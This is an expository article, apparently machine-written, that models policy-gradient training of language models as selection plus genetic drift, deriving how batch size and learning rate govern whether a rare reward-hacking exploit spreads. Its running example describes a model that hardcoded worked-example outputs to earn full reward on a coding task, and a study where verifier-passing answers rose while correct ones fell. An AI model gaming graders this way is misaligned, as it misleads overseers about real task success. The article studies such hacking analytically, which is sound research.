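# Batch size and learning rate as drift versus selection in policy-gradient training

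## What are gradient noise and genetic drift?

Policy-gradient methods are a family of algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards instead of worked answers. The system acts, a grader scores what it did, and the algorithm makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. AI developers use these methods to train language models on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. In population biology, genetic drift is the part of a change in a gene variant's frequency that comes from chance alone, because a finite number of offspring rarely reproduces the parents' frequencies exactly. Chance affects training in a similar way, because the algorithm estimates which behaviour scores better from a limited number of attempts, and random variation in those attempts also changes the system.

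### A policy-gradient step

A policy is a rule that gives each possible behaviour a probability. For a language model, the behaviours are the texts it might write in answer to a prompt. In one training step the algorithm draws B complete outputs, called rollouts, from the policy; B is the batch size. A reward function gives each rollout a number r. The algorithm subtracts a baseline b, a reference value such as the policy's average reward, and the difference r − b is the rollout's advantage. It then adjusts the policy's parameters θ:

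θ ← θ + η · (1/B) · Σ (rᵢ − b) · ∇ log π(xᵢ)

Here π(xᵢ) is the probability of rollout xᵢ under the policy, and ∇ log π(xᵢ) is the direction in which a small parameter change raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The update therefore makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The learning rate η scales the whole update. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (Fabbricatore and Palyulin, 2022) bases its analysis on the same product of advantage and gradient, for one action at a time.

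The baseline does not bias the step as long as it does not depend on the rollout. Probabilities must sum to one, so pushing every rollout with equal strength cancels out on average. The baseline does change how far the step from a single batch can stray from the average step. Many methods for language models take the baseline from other rollouts of the same prompt, and some also divide the advantage by the spread of rewards in that group.

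### An exploit with a probability of 1 in 100

A reward function checks only what its designers thought to check. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) describes reward hacking as exploiting flaws or loopholes in the reward signal to get a high reward without doing the intended task. In one of its training environments, the model sees a programming problem with a few worked examples, and a program that only reproduces those examples gets the full reward. One problem asks how many ways there are to fill a grid with three colours so that no two neighbouring cells match. A model answered with a program that returns 6 for a one-by-two grid, 3 for a one-by-one grid, 580,986 for a five-by-five grid, and 0 for every other grid. The three nonzero answers are copied from the worked examples, so the program gets the same reward as a correct solution without solving the problem.

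This kind of behaviour is an exploit. The exploit earns no more than a correct solution, so it has an advantage only because some honest attempts fail.

Now reduce the policy to two behaviours, an honest attempt with a probability of 99 in 100 and an exploit with a probability p of 1 in 100. Elementary probability gives the number of exploit rollouts in a batch:

| Exploit rollouts in the batch | Chance at B = 16 | Share of the sample | Chance at B = 256 | Share of the sample |
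|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.1% | 0% | 7.6% | 0% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 6.3% | 19.7% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 12.5% | 25.4% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 0.05% | 18.8% | 21.7% | 1.2% |
| 4 or more | under 0.01% | 25% or more | 25.5% | 1.6% or more |

If the true share is 1%, the share in a sample of 16 rollouts is zero in about six batches out of seven and at least 1/16, more than six times the true value, in the rest. With 256 rollouts, the count is usually between one and five. The standard deviation of the sampled share is √(p(1−p)/B), which is 2.5 percentage points at B = 16 and 0.6 points at B = 256, so making the batch sixteen times as large cuts the scatter to a quarter. By default, Deng and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts for each of 16 prompts, or 256 per step.

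This scatter carries over into the update. Gradient noise is the difference between the step a particular batch produces and the average step over all batches the same policy could have produced. Suppose the exploit always earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the baseline is the policy's average reward, 0.505. The policy has a single parameter, the exploit's log-odds, log(p/(1−p)). The gradient of a rollout's log-probability is 0.99 for an exploit and −0.01 for an honest attempt, and the average step raises the log-odds by about 0.005η.

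Hardly any batch of 16 produces that average step. A batch with one exploit rollout is rare, but it raises the exploit's log-odds by about 0.031η, six times the average. A batch with none changes them very little, in a direction that depends on how the honest attempts fared. If 11 of the 16 pass, honest attempts score above the baseline on average, and the exploit's log-odds fall by about 0.002η. The log-odds fall in about 34% of batches at B = 16 and about 3% at B = 256, even though the exploit earns twice as much on average as an honest attempt.

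Gradient noise also occurs in ordinary supervised training, where each step uses a small random part of a fixed set of examples. Adhikari, Kabakçıoğlu and colleagues (2023) study this case in *Machine learning in and out of equilibrium*. There too the noise averages to zero and shrinks as the batch grows. But a fixed data set keeps its rare examples however the network changes, and an algorithm that works through the whole set will use every one of them. In policy-gradient training, the policy generates its own data, so if the exploit becomes rarer, the next batches hold less evidence about it.

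### When reward hacking begins

Reward hacking onset is the first training step at which the share of sampled rollouts that exhibit hacking reaches a stated threshold. Deng and colleagues set the threshold at one half. A threshold of one tenth could give an earlier onset for the same run, so an onset time means little without its threshold. The definition uses the sampled share, not the policy's true probability of hacking. In a batch of 256 independent rollouts with a true share of one half, the sampled share has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so a batch can reach the threshold a little early by chance. This effect is small compared with the differences between runs. Deng and colleagues report that repeated runs with identical settings begin to hack at different times.

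*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes training a model against a flawed automatic test when the exploit was already common. The share of answers that the test accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that was correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five seeds (runs that differed only in their random choices) moved in the same direction. This is expected, because about 39% of answers (69.5% minus 30.5%) already passed the test without being correct before this training began. With 16 rollouts per round, the chance that a round contains no such answer is about 4 in 10,000. For an exploit that appears in 1 in 100 answers, the chance is 85%, so agreement among five runs with a common exploit is little evidence of what would happen with a rare one.

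### The Wright-Fisher model

Population geneticists have studied the fate of rare variants for about a century. Their standard starting point is the Wright-Fisher model, which bears the names of Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher. A population has N members, and in each generation N offspring replace all of them. Every offspring copies the variant of a parent picked at random. If a variant has frequency p among the parents, the number of offspring that carry it follows the same distribution as the number of exploit rollouts in a batch of N. Its new frequency is p on average, with variance p(1−p)/N. (In species whose members carry two copies of each gene, 2N takes the place of N.)

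The next generation starts from the new frequency. Nothing pulls the variant back to where it was, so the chance errors accumulate until its frequency reaches either 0, which biologists call loss, or 1, which they call fixation. Both are permanent unless mutation or migration brings a missing variant back. For a variant with no effect on reproduction, the probability of fixation is its present frequency. A variant that starts at 1 in 100 takes over, on average, in one population out of 100 and disappears from the other 99.

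Selection occurs when carriers and non-carriers reproduce at different average rates. Suppose a carrier leaves on average 1 + s offspring for every one that a non-carrier leaves, where s is the selection coefficient. The odds p/(1−p) then grow by a factor of 1 + s each generation, and for small s the log-odds rise by about s. Selection is thus the average change in frequency caused by differences in reproduction (or, in training, in reward), and drift is the random part of the change.

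An advantage does little to prevent the loss of a rare variant. In a population of 100 with a single carrier, the chance that no offspring inherits the variant is 36.6% if it is neutral and 34.8% if it has a 5% advantage. The advantage matters only if the variant survives long enough for the effect to compound.

Batch size and population size have different effects. In the Wright-Fisher model, the sample becomes the next population, so a variant is lost if none of the 16 individuals in a generation carries it. In training, the sample only changes the policy slightly, so a batch of 16 without an exploit leaves the exploit's probability almost unchanged. The size of the policy change depends on the learning rate, which has no counterpart in a count of offspring.

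### Effective population size

A head count is also a poor guide to the strength of drift in real animal populations, so biologists use the effective population size, Ne, the size of an idealised population that would show the same amount of drift. Mergeay, Gargiulo and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Effective Population Size in Conservation and Biodiversity Monitoring*, trace the idea to Wright in 1931. Wright had noticed that when some parents leave far more offspring than others, the population drifts as much as a smaller one. His most striking example was a breed of nearly 700 horses with an effective size of about two dozen. Breeders had favoured a few stallions, so which variants survived depended on the luck of those few.

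With Nm breeding males and Nf breeding females, and no other source of inequality, the effective size is Ne = 4NmNf/(Nm + Nf). Six stallions and 600 mares have an effective size of about 24. Mergeay and colleagues use a more general formula, Ne = 4(Nc − 2)/(Vk + 2), where Nc is the head count and Vk is the variance in the number of offspring per parent. A variance of 2 gives an effective size close to the head count, and a variance of 10 gives about a third of that.

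A larger head count also doesn't raise the effective size in proportion. *Genetic Diversity and Relatedness among Captive African Painted Dogs in North America* puts the effective size of 137 captive dogs at about 18 to 37, depending on how their keepers are assumed to arrange mating. The European population had nearly twice as many dogs (247), but its effective size was only about a third larger.

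The definition of effective population size (Ne) does not require genes. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* applies it to traits that people learn from one another, and warns that measures of Ne that usually agree can diverge in such systems. The same caution applies to training, because rollouts with large advantages move the policy more than the rest, much as popular stallions have more influence on a breed. The number of rollouts is therefore not enough to determine an effective population size. Adhikari and colleagues, who compare neural-network training with the Wright-Fisher model, point out that the noise also differs. The effective population size controls the extent of the fluctuations in the biological model, whereas in supervised training their form depends on the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and on how the algorithm picks its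 batches. Using one number to describe the noise in a policy-gradient run would therefore need to be justified by a derivation.

### Two opposite meanings of "drift"

The literature on this comparison uses "drift" in two opposite senses. Mathematicians often describe a randomly changing quantity with a stochastic differential equation, which adds random fluctuations to an average tendency. They call the average tendency the "drift" and the fluctuations the "diffusion". In population genetics, "drift" refers to the random fluctuations.

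Papers on machine learning use both senses of "drift". Adhikari and colleagues use it for the force that pushes a network down the slope of its loss function, which a biologist would liken to selection. Fabbricatore and Palyulin use both meanings, calling the average change in a policy its drift, part of that average "selection", and the diffusion term "random genetic drift". From here on, "drift" means genetic drift, the random part of a change in frequency, and "mean change" refers to the average part of a stochastic differential equation.

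### Can chance remove a behaviour that the reward favours?

In biology, drift can eliminate an advantageous variant. *Decoding populations in the ocean microbiome* notes that this is more likely when the effective population size (Ne) is small, and that the outcome depends on the product of Ne and the strength of selection. In training, a softmax policy, the usual kind, gives every action a probability above zero, so an exploit cannot disappear completely the way a gene variant can, but it can become so improbable that the rest of training never samples it. It is less obvious whether gradient noise can do that to an exploit that earns more than honest work, or whether it only delays the exploit's rise.

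## How does a policy-gradient update become selection plus drift?

In population genetics, the product of the effective population size and the selection coefficient, Ne·s, measures the strength of selection relative to drift. To find the corresponding product for training, we need the average change in the exploit's probability p in a single step and the variance of that change over all the batches the same policy could have produced.

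### An update made directly on probabilities

Keep the policy with two behaviours, an exploit with probability p and an honest attempt with probability 1 − p. For each rollout, let A be its advantage, and let e be 1 if it is an exploit and 0 if it is honest. A simple learning rule changes p directly:

p ← p + η · (1/B) · Σ Aᵢ(eᵢ − p)

An exploit rollout with a positive advantage A raises p by ηA(1 − p)/B, and an honest one lowers it by ηAp/B. For small steps, this is the natural policy gradient update, which rescales the ordinary gradient so that the change in the probabilities doesn't depend on which parameters describe the policy.

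The Wright-Fisher model is a special case of this rule. If every rollout had the same advantage A, and ηA equalled 1, the old p would cancel and the new p would be the exploit's share of the sample. In training, ηA is usually far below 1, so a single batch changes p only slightly.

Now take the average. Write a₁ for the mean advantage of an exploit rollout and a₀ for that of an honest one. A rollout is an exploit with probability p and then contributes a₁(1 − p) on average. It is honest with probability 1 − p and then contributes −a₀p. The sum is p(1 − p)(a₁ − a₀). The baseline cancels in the difference, which leaves the reward gap Δ:

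mean change in p = ηΔp(1 − p)

The variance takes one more line. Let σ₁² and σ₀² be the variances of the reward within each behaviour. The mean square of A(e − p) is p(1 − p)²(σ₁² + a₁²) + (1 − p)p²(σ₀² + a₀²). Subtracting the square of the mean and collecting terms gives p(1 − p)V, where

V = (1 − p)σ₁² + pσ₀² + [(1 − p)a₁ + pa₀]²

Averaging over B independent rollouts divides this by B, and the learning rate multiplies it by η²:

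variance of the change in p = η²Vp(1 − p)/B

V weights each behaviour's reward variance by the other behaviour's probability. When the exploit is rare, V is therefore close to σ₁² + a₁², the mean squared advantage of an exploit rollout. Honest rollouts contribute little to V, even though they are far more numerous, because each one barely moves p.

### Matching the Wright-Fisher model

In the Wright-Fisher model with weak selection, the mean change in frequency is sp(1 − p) and the variance is p(1 − p)/Ne. The update has the same form, so the two can be matched term by term:

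s = ηΔ  Ne = B/(η²V)  Ne·s = BΔ/(ηV)

In the earlier example, the exploit always earns 1, an honest attempt earns 1 half the time, and p is 1 in 100, so Δ is 0.5 and V is about 0.243. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 16, s is 0.05, Ne is about 6,600 and Ne·s is about 330. The effective population is about 400 times the batch size because each step replaces only a small part of the policy, so the current policy still reflects many earlier batches.

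The learning rate and the batch size enter Ne·s only through their ratio, η/B. Halving the learning rate halves the selection per step but cuts the variance per step to a quarter. The policy then needs twice as many steps for the same amount of selection, and over those steps it accumulates half as much variance. Doubling the batch at the old learning rate has the same effect. In both cases the run spends twice as many rollouts for the same progress, which suggests another way to write the product:

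Ne·s = (rollouts spent while selection raises the log-odds by 1) × Δ²/V

This follows from the formulas above, because raising the log-odds by 1 takes 1/(ηΔ) steps of B rollouts each.

Two features of this match have no counterpart in biology. First, a policy drifts only if advantages differ from zero, whereas a neutral gene variant drifts even in a uniform environment. If every rollout's reward equaled the baseline, V would be zero and Ne infinite, whatever the batch size. Second, doubling every reward doubles Δ and quadruples V, so it changes Ne·s exactly as doubling the learning rate would.

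Because of the second feature, a larger reward gap can lower Ne·s for an exploit that always receives the same reward. If the baseline is the policy's average reward and the exploit is rare, V is close to Δ², and Ne·s is close to B/(ηΔ), which falls as Δ grows. The larger gap strengthens selection, but it also makes each sampled exploit rollout push the policy harder.

### Selection, mutation and drift in one equation

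Fabbricatore and Palyulin reached a similar result by a different route. They study natural policy gradient with a single sample per step and normally distributed rewards, and they describe the policy with a stochastic differential equation. In the notation used here, their result for two behaviours is

mean change in p = ηΔp(1 − p) + (η²/2)(1 − 2p)m
variance = η²Vp(1 − p) + terms of order η⁴

where m = (1 − p)(σ₁² + a₁²) + p(σ₀² + a₀²). They compare this with an equation from Motoo Kimura, who described gene frequencies by selection, mutation and drift (and also used such equations to calculate the probability of fixation). Their V is the one derived above, and setting B = 1 in that derivation reproduces their selection and leading drift terms. Anyone who repeats the comparison should watch for a factor of two, since Fabbricatore and Palyulin give a diffusion coefficient, which is half the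 variance.

They call the term with m mutation. The algorithm changes the policy's log-odds, and the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities is S-shaped. If a behaviour has a probability of 1%, raising its log-odds by 1 gives 2.7% and lowering them by 1 gives 0.4%, for an average of 1.5%. Random steps of equal size in both directions therefore raise the average probability of a rare behaviour and lower that of a common one. In a population where two variants mutate into each other at the same rate μ, mutation changes the frequency p of one variant by μ(1 − 2p) per generation, so η²m/2 corresponds to μ.

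At p = 0 the selection term and the main drift term are both zero, but the mutation term stays positive, so in theory a behaviour never disappears for good. Fabbricatore and Palyulin conclude that a large learning rate pushes the policy away from always choosing one action, while a small one lets it settle on the best action.

The mutation term protects a rare exploit from disappearing less well than biological mutation would. Biological mutation can create a variant that no member of the population carries. In training, the mutation term is an average over possible batches, and most of its effect on a rare exploit comes from the few batches that contain one. If the policy never samples the exploit, the updates have no comparable tendency to bring it back.

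The approximation also fails for very rare behaviours, because it assumes small steps in the log-odds. Under natural policy gradient, one exploit rollout shifts the log-odds by about ηA/(Bp), which grows without limit as p approaches zero. In one simulation, Fabbricatore and Palyulin use a learning rate of 0.01 and start the better action at a probability of 0.025. A single reward of 1 then moves the log-odds by 0.4, which is tolerable. At a probability of 0.001, the same reward would move them by 10, and a reward of −1 would divide the odds by about 22,000. The formula therefore does not reliably predict whether a nearly extinct behaviour can recover.

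### The ordinary softmax update

Most policy-gradient training doesn't use the natural gradient. In an ordinary softmax policy with a single parameter θ, the exploit's log-odds, the same sum over rollouts is added to the log-odds instead of the probability:

θ ← θ + η · (1/B) · Σ Aᵢ(eᵢ − p)

A small change in the log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. The ordinary update therefore acts on p like the direct update with the learning rate reduced from η to ηp(1 − p). Putting this reduced rate into the earlier formulas gives the right-hand column of this table (derived here). The numbers use the running example with p = 0.01, η = 0.1 and B = 16.

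| | Direct update on probabilities | Ordinary softmax update |
|---|---|---|
| Mean change in p | ηΔp(1 − p) | ηΔp²(1 − p)² |
| Variance of the change | η²Vp(1 − p)/B | η²Vp³(1 − p)³/B |
| s | ηΔ | ηΔp(1 − p) |
| Ne | B/(η²V) | B/(η²Vp²(1 − p)²) |
| Ne·s | BΔ/(ηV) | BΔ/(ηVp(1 − p)) |
| Ne·s in the example | about 330 | about 33,000 |
| Steps to raise the log-odds by 1, at the initial rate | 20 | about 2,000 |

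In the ordinary update, s and Ne vary with how often the policy samples an exploit. When the exploit is rare, selection is weak because the policy seldom samples it and each sample moves the log-odds by a limited amount, and drift is even weaker. Both strengthen as the exploit becomes more common, then weaken again once it dominates.

If p stays roughly constant while selection raises the log-odds by 1, drift adds a variance of ηV/(BΔp(1 − p)) to the log-odds under the direct update and ηV/(BΔ) under the ordinary update. Both variances are proportional to η/B, but only the direct update's variance grows as the exploit becomes rarer. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.55 under the direct update and 0.055 under the ordinary one.

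Because the mapping from log-odds to probabilities is curved, there is still a mutation-like term, but for a rare exploit it is about η²Vp²/(2B), so it shrinks as p falls. The expansion is more reliable here than for the natural gradient, because one rollout moves the log-odds by at most η|A|/B, no matter how rare the exploit is.

### A Wright-Fisher noise term for GRPO

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar analysis to GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method for training language models. GRPO samples G rollouts for one prompt and normalises each reward using the group's mean and standard deviation. Rad and colleagues group possible answers into a few "modes", which are recurring ways of solving a problem, and treat each mode as one behaviour. With two modes, the mean change contains p²(1 − p)², as in the right-hand column above, but the gap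 in normalised advantage replaces the reward gap.

The two-behaviour model leaves out an effect that appears in Rad and colleagues' version with many modes. When each mode has its own score in the softmax, the speed at which probability moves between two classes of answers depends on how concentrated each class is. Rad and colleagues square each mode's share of its class, add the squares across both classes, and multiply the rate by the total. With one exploit and one honest method, this factor is 2, because both scores move at each step. With ten equally likely variants on each side, it is 0.2, so the exploit spreads ten times more slowly. Natural policy gradient has no such factor, so under it a class whose members all earn the same reward behaves exactly like a single behaviour.

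Rad and colleagues then add chance to the picture, and they call the effect of sampling only G rollouts "genetic drift". Their equation is

dp = (mean change) dt + (η√ν/√G) · Σ(p)^½ dW

Here p is the vector of the modes' probabilities, dW is random noise, and ν sets its overall strength. Σ(p) is the covariance matrix of a single random draw from the policy. For two modes, this noise gives each probability a variance of η²νp(1 − p)/G per step, which is the Wright-Fisher form.

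The Wright-Fisher form doesn't fit the GRPO update that Rad and colleagues derive. Sampling a batch of G rollouts adds noise to the softmax scores, with covariance proportional to Σ(p)/G. Converting a change in scores into a change in probabilities multiplies the change by Σ(p), so it multiplies the covariance by Σ(p) twice. The noise in the probabilities should therefore have covariance proportional to Σ(p)³/G, or, for two modes, variance proportional to p³(1 − p)³/G (derived here). The Wright-Fisher form would suit the natural-gradient flow that Rad and colleagues give for a variant of GRPO that penalizes how far each step moves the policy.

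The mismatch matters most for rare behaviours. At a probability of 1 in 100, the Wright-Fisher term gives a variance about 10,000 times too large for an ordinary softmax update. Combining it with Rad and colleagues' mean change for GRPO would make Ne·s equal to BΔp(1 − p)/(ηV), or about 3 in the running example instead of 33,000. Ne·s would also shrink as the exploit became rarer, whereas in the consistent calculation it grows. Rad and colleagues do allow the noise strength to vary with the state of the policy, but only by a factor of order one, which is too little to correct the mismatch.

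For the noise equation they cite *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, a 2025 workshop paper by Dang, Baek and colleagues. According to its abstract, the paper proves that common fine-tuning methods concentrate a model's answers on a single line of reasoning, but the abstract doesn't mention a diffusion equation. A companion paper, *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), contains a proof of this kind of concentration. It considers a softmax policy with several equally good actions and one bad one, and argues that REINFORCE (the basic policy-gradient method) and a simplified GRPO both end up choosing the same good action every time. The proof uses discrete steps and doesn't use a Wright-Fisher equation.

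One step of that proof also fails. The proof requires the expected odds against the leading action to fall with every update, but it derives this from a bound on the inverse of those odds, which does not imply it. For example, two equally good actions might have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, alongside a bad action with negligible probability. Under REINFORCE with a learning rate of 0.1 and no baseline, the leader's log-odds rise by 0.08 with probability 0.6 and fall by 0.12 with probability 0.4. Their average change is zero, but the expected odds against the leader rise by about 0.5%.

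In this limiting case, the log-odds follow an unbiased random walk whose typical steps shrink as one action takes over. The walk cannot settle at a finite value, and because its steps are bounded and unbiased, it cannot drift off to infinity in one direction either. The policy can choose one action almost every time for a very long period, but the other action eventually becomes likely again. Loss and fixation are therefore temporary in a softmax policy, whereas they are permanent in a population without mutation.

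### Finite batches in game learning

Researchers studying learning in games encountered the same distinction earlier. *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (Realpe-Gomez, Szczesny and colleagues, 2018) continues work that Tobias Galla, a coauthor, began in 2009. In its model, players repeat a game and revise their strategies only after every N rounds. The batch size N takes the place of the population size, and when N is very large, the model follows the deterministic equations of evolutionary game theory.

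One of their examples is the Hawk-Dove game, in which each of two players does best by being aggressive when the other yields. If both players start with the same strategy, the deterministic equations lead them to play each option half the time. In a finite batch, the players observe slightly different behaviour, which breaks the symmetry. One player, determined at random, ends up almost always aggressive, and the other almost always yields. Larger batches only delay this outcome, and the delay grows with the logarithm of the batch size.

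Near the balanced state, they calculate that the difference between the players grows at rate β/4, where β is the learning rate, and that the noise has variance β²/(64N). Dividing the variance by the growth rate gives β/(16N), which is again proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, although these players learn from what each strategy would have earned rather than from a sampled policy gradient.

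Unlike in an evolving population, drift alone cannot bring about fixation among these learners. Realpe-Gomez and colleagues find that learners settle on a pure strategy only if the deterministic dynamics also lead to one. In the Hawk-Dove game they do, and noise only determines which of the possible endpoints the learners reach. Gradually forgetting old results acts like mutation and keeps learners from settling on a pure strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, tuned so that the balanced state neither attracts nor repels, the time learners take to wander a fixed distance from that state grows in proportion to the batch size, just as neutral drift slows with population size.

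These results come mostly from simulations in which a player counts as settled once its probabilities are within 0.00001 of 0 or 1. They agree with the random-walk argument above and are a reason not to carry over the idea of permanent loss. If an exploit has a positive reward gap, its probability rises on average from any starting value, so in this model noise has to continually offset that rise to keep the probability low.

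### Is gradient descent like natural selection?

Arguments over whether gradient descent is "equivalent" to natural selection usually concern a different population, made up of whole parameter vectors (in effect, many versions of a network) that mutate and compete. In a simple model, each parent produces a slightly altered copy, and the fitter of the two is more likely to survive. When mutations are very small, the average step points along the fitness gradient, as in gradient ascent.

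A common objection is that gradient noise and mutation noise have different shapes. If every training example pushes two parameters in a fixed proportion, a batch will always move them together, while random mutations move them independently. The step size also differs, because the selection model multiplies the gradient by a factor that depends on the gradient's length, while plain gradient descent uses a constant factor. The agreement in direction is less impressive than it sounds, because any method that compares fitness only within a tiny neighbourhood will tend to follow the gradient, since nothing else there singles out a direction. With larger mutations, selection also begins to respond to the curvature of the fitness landscape.

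Defenders of the comparison can reply that richer models of selection, with varying environments, also produce correlated changes, and that practical optimisers alter the step size anyway. Adam, a widely used optimiser, rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. This reply supports a loose resemblance but not equivalence, because differences between update rules matter in practice. Adam often trains faster than plain gradient descent and reaches solutions with different properties.

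Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, replaces the loose resemblance with a precise condition. He divides an asexual population of parameter vectors into small lineages and works out how much random drift each must undergo for the total to evolve correctly. To leading order, the covariance of the required noise is

W = μ²I − (V′ − V)

where μ is the mutation rate, I the identity matrix, and V and V′ are a lineage's genetic variance before and after the generation (unrelated to the advantage variance above). Stochastic gradient descent becomes a faithful simulation of evolution once this noise is added, whereas Adam also needs a change to its momentum, the running average of past gradients that it follows. Grimmer criticises earlier unifying accounts for adding a noise term without deriving it from genetic drift.

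However, his noise is added to an optimiser and is separate from the noise that batches already produce. If the variance within a lineage stays constant, the formula reduces to μ²I, which is equally strong in every direction and doesn't depend on the batch size. It answers the objection about the shape of the noise for populations of parameter vectors, but it doesn't estimate how far a batch of rollouts will push an exploit.

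For a policy over behaviours, the derivation needs no assumption about mutations, because the sampled behaviours serve as the population. The noise comes from the algorithm's sampling, and the learning rate appears explicitly in s and Ne. The objection about gradient length therefore doesn't apply to a plain policy-gradient update, but it does apply with Adam, because Adam rescales the gradient and a single constant η no longer describes the step.

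The objection about the shape of the noise applies more directly. With two behaviours and one parameter, noise can act in only one direction, so correlations cannot arise, but the noise must still depend on p in the right way, as the GRPO equation shows. In a real network, rollouts share parameters, so a batch of honest attempts at unrelated problems can shift the exploit's log-odds even if no rollout in the batch contains the exploit. The formulas for two behaviours leave that noise out.

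## Which training settings play the part of population size in language models?

For a policy with two behaviours, the learning rate η and the batch size B affect the balance between selection and drift only through the ratio η/B. Researchers have used the same ratio to measure noise in supervised training since about 2017. Language-model training complicates this relationship because the usual optimiser rescales the gradient, the same rollouts are often used for several updates, and a rollout's advantage depends on the other rollouts in its group.

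### Noise in plain gradient descent

In plain stochastic gradient descent, the ratio arises as it did for the two-behaviour policy, because the variance per step is proportional to η²/B and the number of steps needed to cover a given distance is proportional to 1/η.

*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) gives the noise level as η(N/B − 1), where η is the learning rate, N is the number of training examples and B is the batch size. When the batch is a small part of the data set, this is close to ηN/B. Smith and Le found that, at a fixed learning rate, one batch size gives the best accuracy on new data, and that this size grows in proportion to both η and N. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports that Jastrzębski and colleagues derived a similar measure from a different stochastic differential equation. Policy-gradient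 training generates new data for every batch, so N has no counterpart there, but η/B still measures the noise.

The ratio explains the linear scaling rule, in which practitioners multiply the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. They first found the rule by experiment. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, recount that an early analysis favoured multiplying the learning rate by the square root of the factor, until Jastrzębski and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that the problem needed a continuous-time treatment. Scaling η with the square root of B keeps the variance of a single step constant, but a larger η also covers the same distance in fewer steps, which the linear rule takes into account.

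Earlier proofs that the continuous-time equation is accurate required unrealistically small learning rates. In *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, Li, Malladi and Arora show that for networks with normalisation layers, a common component, the equation fails unless the squared length of the average gradient is smaller than the variance of the noise once training has settled. The linear rule can still work where the equation fails, so its success does not confirm the equation.

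### The gradient noise scale

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, use a similar name for a different quantity. Their gradient noise scale, in its simple form, is

B_noise = tr(Σ)/|ḡ|²

where ḡ is the average gradient and tr(Σ) adds up the variances of all its components over single examples. At a batch size of B_noise, noise and signal contribute equally to the batch's gradient. With the best learning rate for each batch size, one step makes 1/(1 + B_noise/B) of the progress that the exact gradient would allow. Far below the noise scale, doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step, and far above it, doubling the batch mostly wastes computation.

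They compared this prediction with the critical batch size, at which a run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. Their measurements included policy-gradient training on seven Atari games and on Dota 2, a video game in which teams of heroes fight each other. In these games, each example is a single frame or observation.

| Task | Noise scale, early | Noise scale, average | Critical batch size, average |
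|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 100–1,000 | 1,000–20,000 | 400–8,000 |
| Dota, one against one | 100,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Dota, five against five | 100,000 | 24,000,000 | over 8,000,000 (estimate) |

The noise scale is only a rough guide, since it was too low by a factor of ten for the smaller Dota game. These numbers also cannot be converted into numbers of rollouts, because one game produces many frames and neighbouring frames are similar.

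The noise scale depends on the training settings as well as on the task. In one test, McCandlish and colleagues lowered η/B by a factor of 16 partway through a run, by changing η, B or both. The noise scale rose by the same factor in every case, and it fell back when they restored the settings. They argue that a lower η/B lets the network settle closer to a minimum of the loss, where the average gradient is smaller relative to the noise.

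The same calculation works for a single behaviour. In the two-behaviour policy, the average gradient of the exploit's log-odds is Δp(1 − p) and its variance per rollout is Vp(1 − p), so the noise scale is V/(Δ²p(1 − p)) (derived here). In the running example, this is about 100 rollouts at p = 0.01 and about 1,000 at p = 0.001. The noise scale of a whole network adds up noise from every parameter, so it doesn't determine how noisy the update to one exploit's log-odds is.

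### What Adam changes

Most language-model training uses Adam or a close variant. For each parameter, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, then multiplies the result by the learning rate η. Malladi and colleagues show the effect of this division using RMSprop, a simpler optimiser that doesn't average the gradient.

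Suppose every batch gives a parameter the gradient ḡ plus noise with standard deviation σ, which is proportional to 1/√B. The running average of the squared gradient settles near ḡ² + σ². When the noise dominates, the square root of this average is close to σ, so each step is about η/σ times the batch's gradient. Each step then has mean ηḡ/σ and variance η², so after k steps the parameter has moved by kηḡ/σ on average, with variance kη².

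Under Adam, a different batch size gives the same result only if the average movement and the variance both stay the same. The learning rate must then be proportional to 1/σ, and so to √B, and the number of steps must be proportional to 1/B, which is the square-root scaling rule. The variance divided by the average movement is ησ/ḡ, which is proportional to η/√B, so η/√B replaces η/B under Adam.

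Under Adam, η in the earlier formulas becomes an effective learning rate proportional to η√B. Quadrupling the batch at the same nominal learning rate then doubles Ne·s, instead of quadrupling it as under plain gradient descent. Selection per step also doubles, because Adam divides by a smaller number when the gradient is less noisy. The formula based on the number of rollouts spent while selection raises the log-odds by 1 stays the same, because the effective learning rate cancels out.

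The support for the square-root rule is weaker than its wide use suggests. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) disputes the formal proof for RMSprop, arguing that the rule changes the starting condition of the equation it is supposed to preserve and seems to hold only near convergence. *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) derives a consistent rule heuristically. In experiments with Adam and RMSprop, McCandlish and colleagues found that the best learning rate grew in proportion to the batch size raised to a power between 0.5 and 1, depending on the task, and then levelled off. They suggest that the running average of squared gradients may react too slowly when the noise level changes.

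This slow reaction could matter for a rare exploit. Suppose a parameter receives almost no gradient until an exploit rollout appears. With common settings (averaging factors of 0.9 and 0.999), that one gradient moves the parameter by a total of about 32η over the following steps, whatever the gradient's size (derived here). Neither a larger batch nor a smaller advantage would therefore reduce the movement. Few parameters are likely to respond only to one exploit, however.

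### Batch-size experiments on language models

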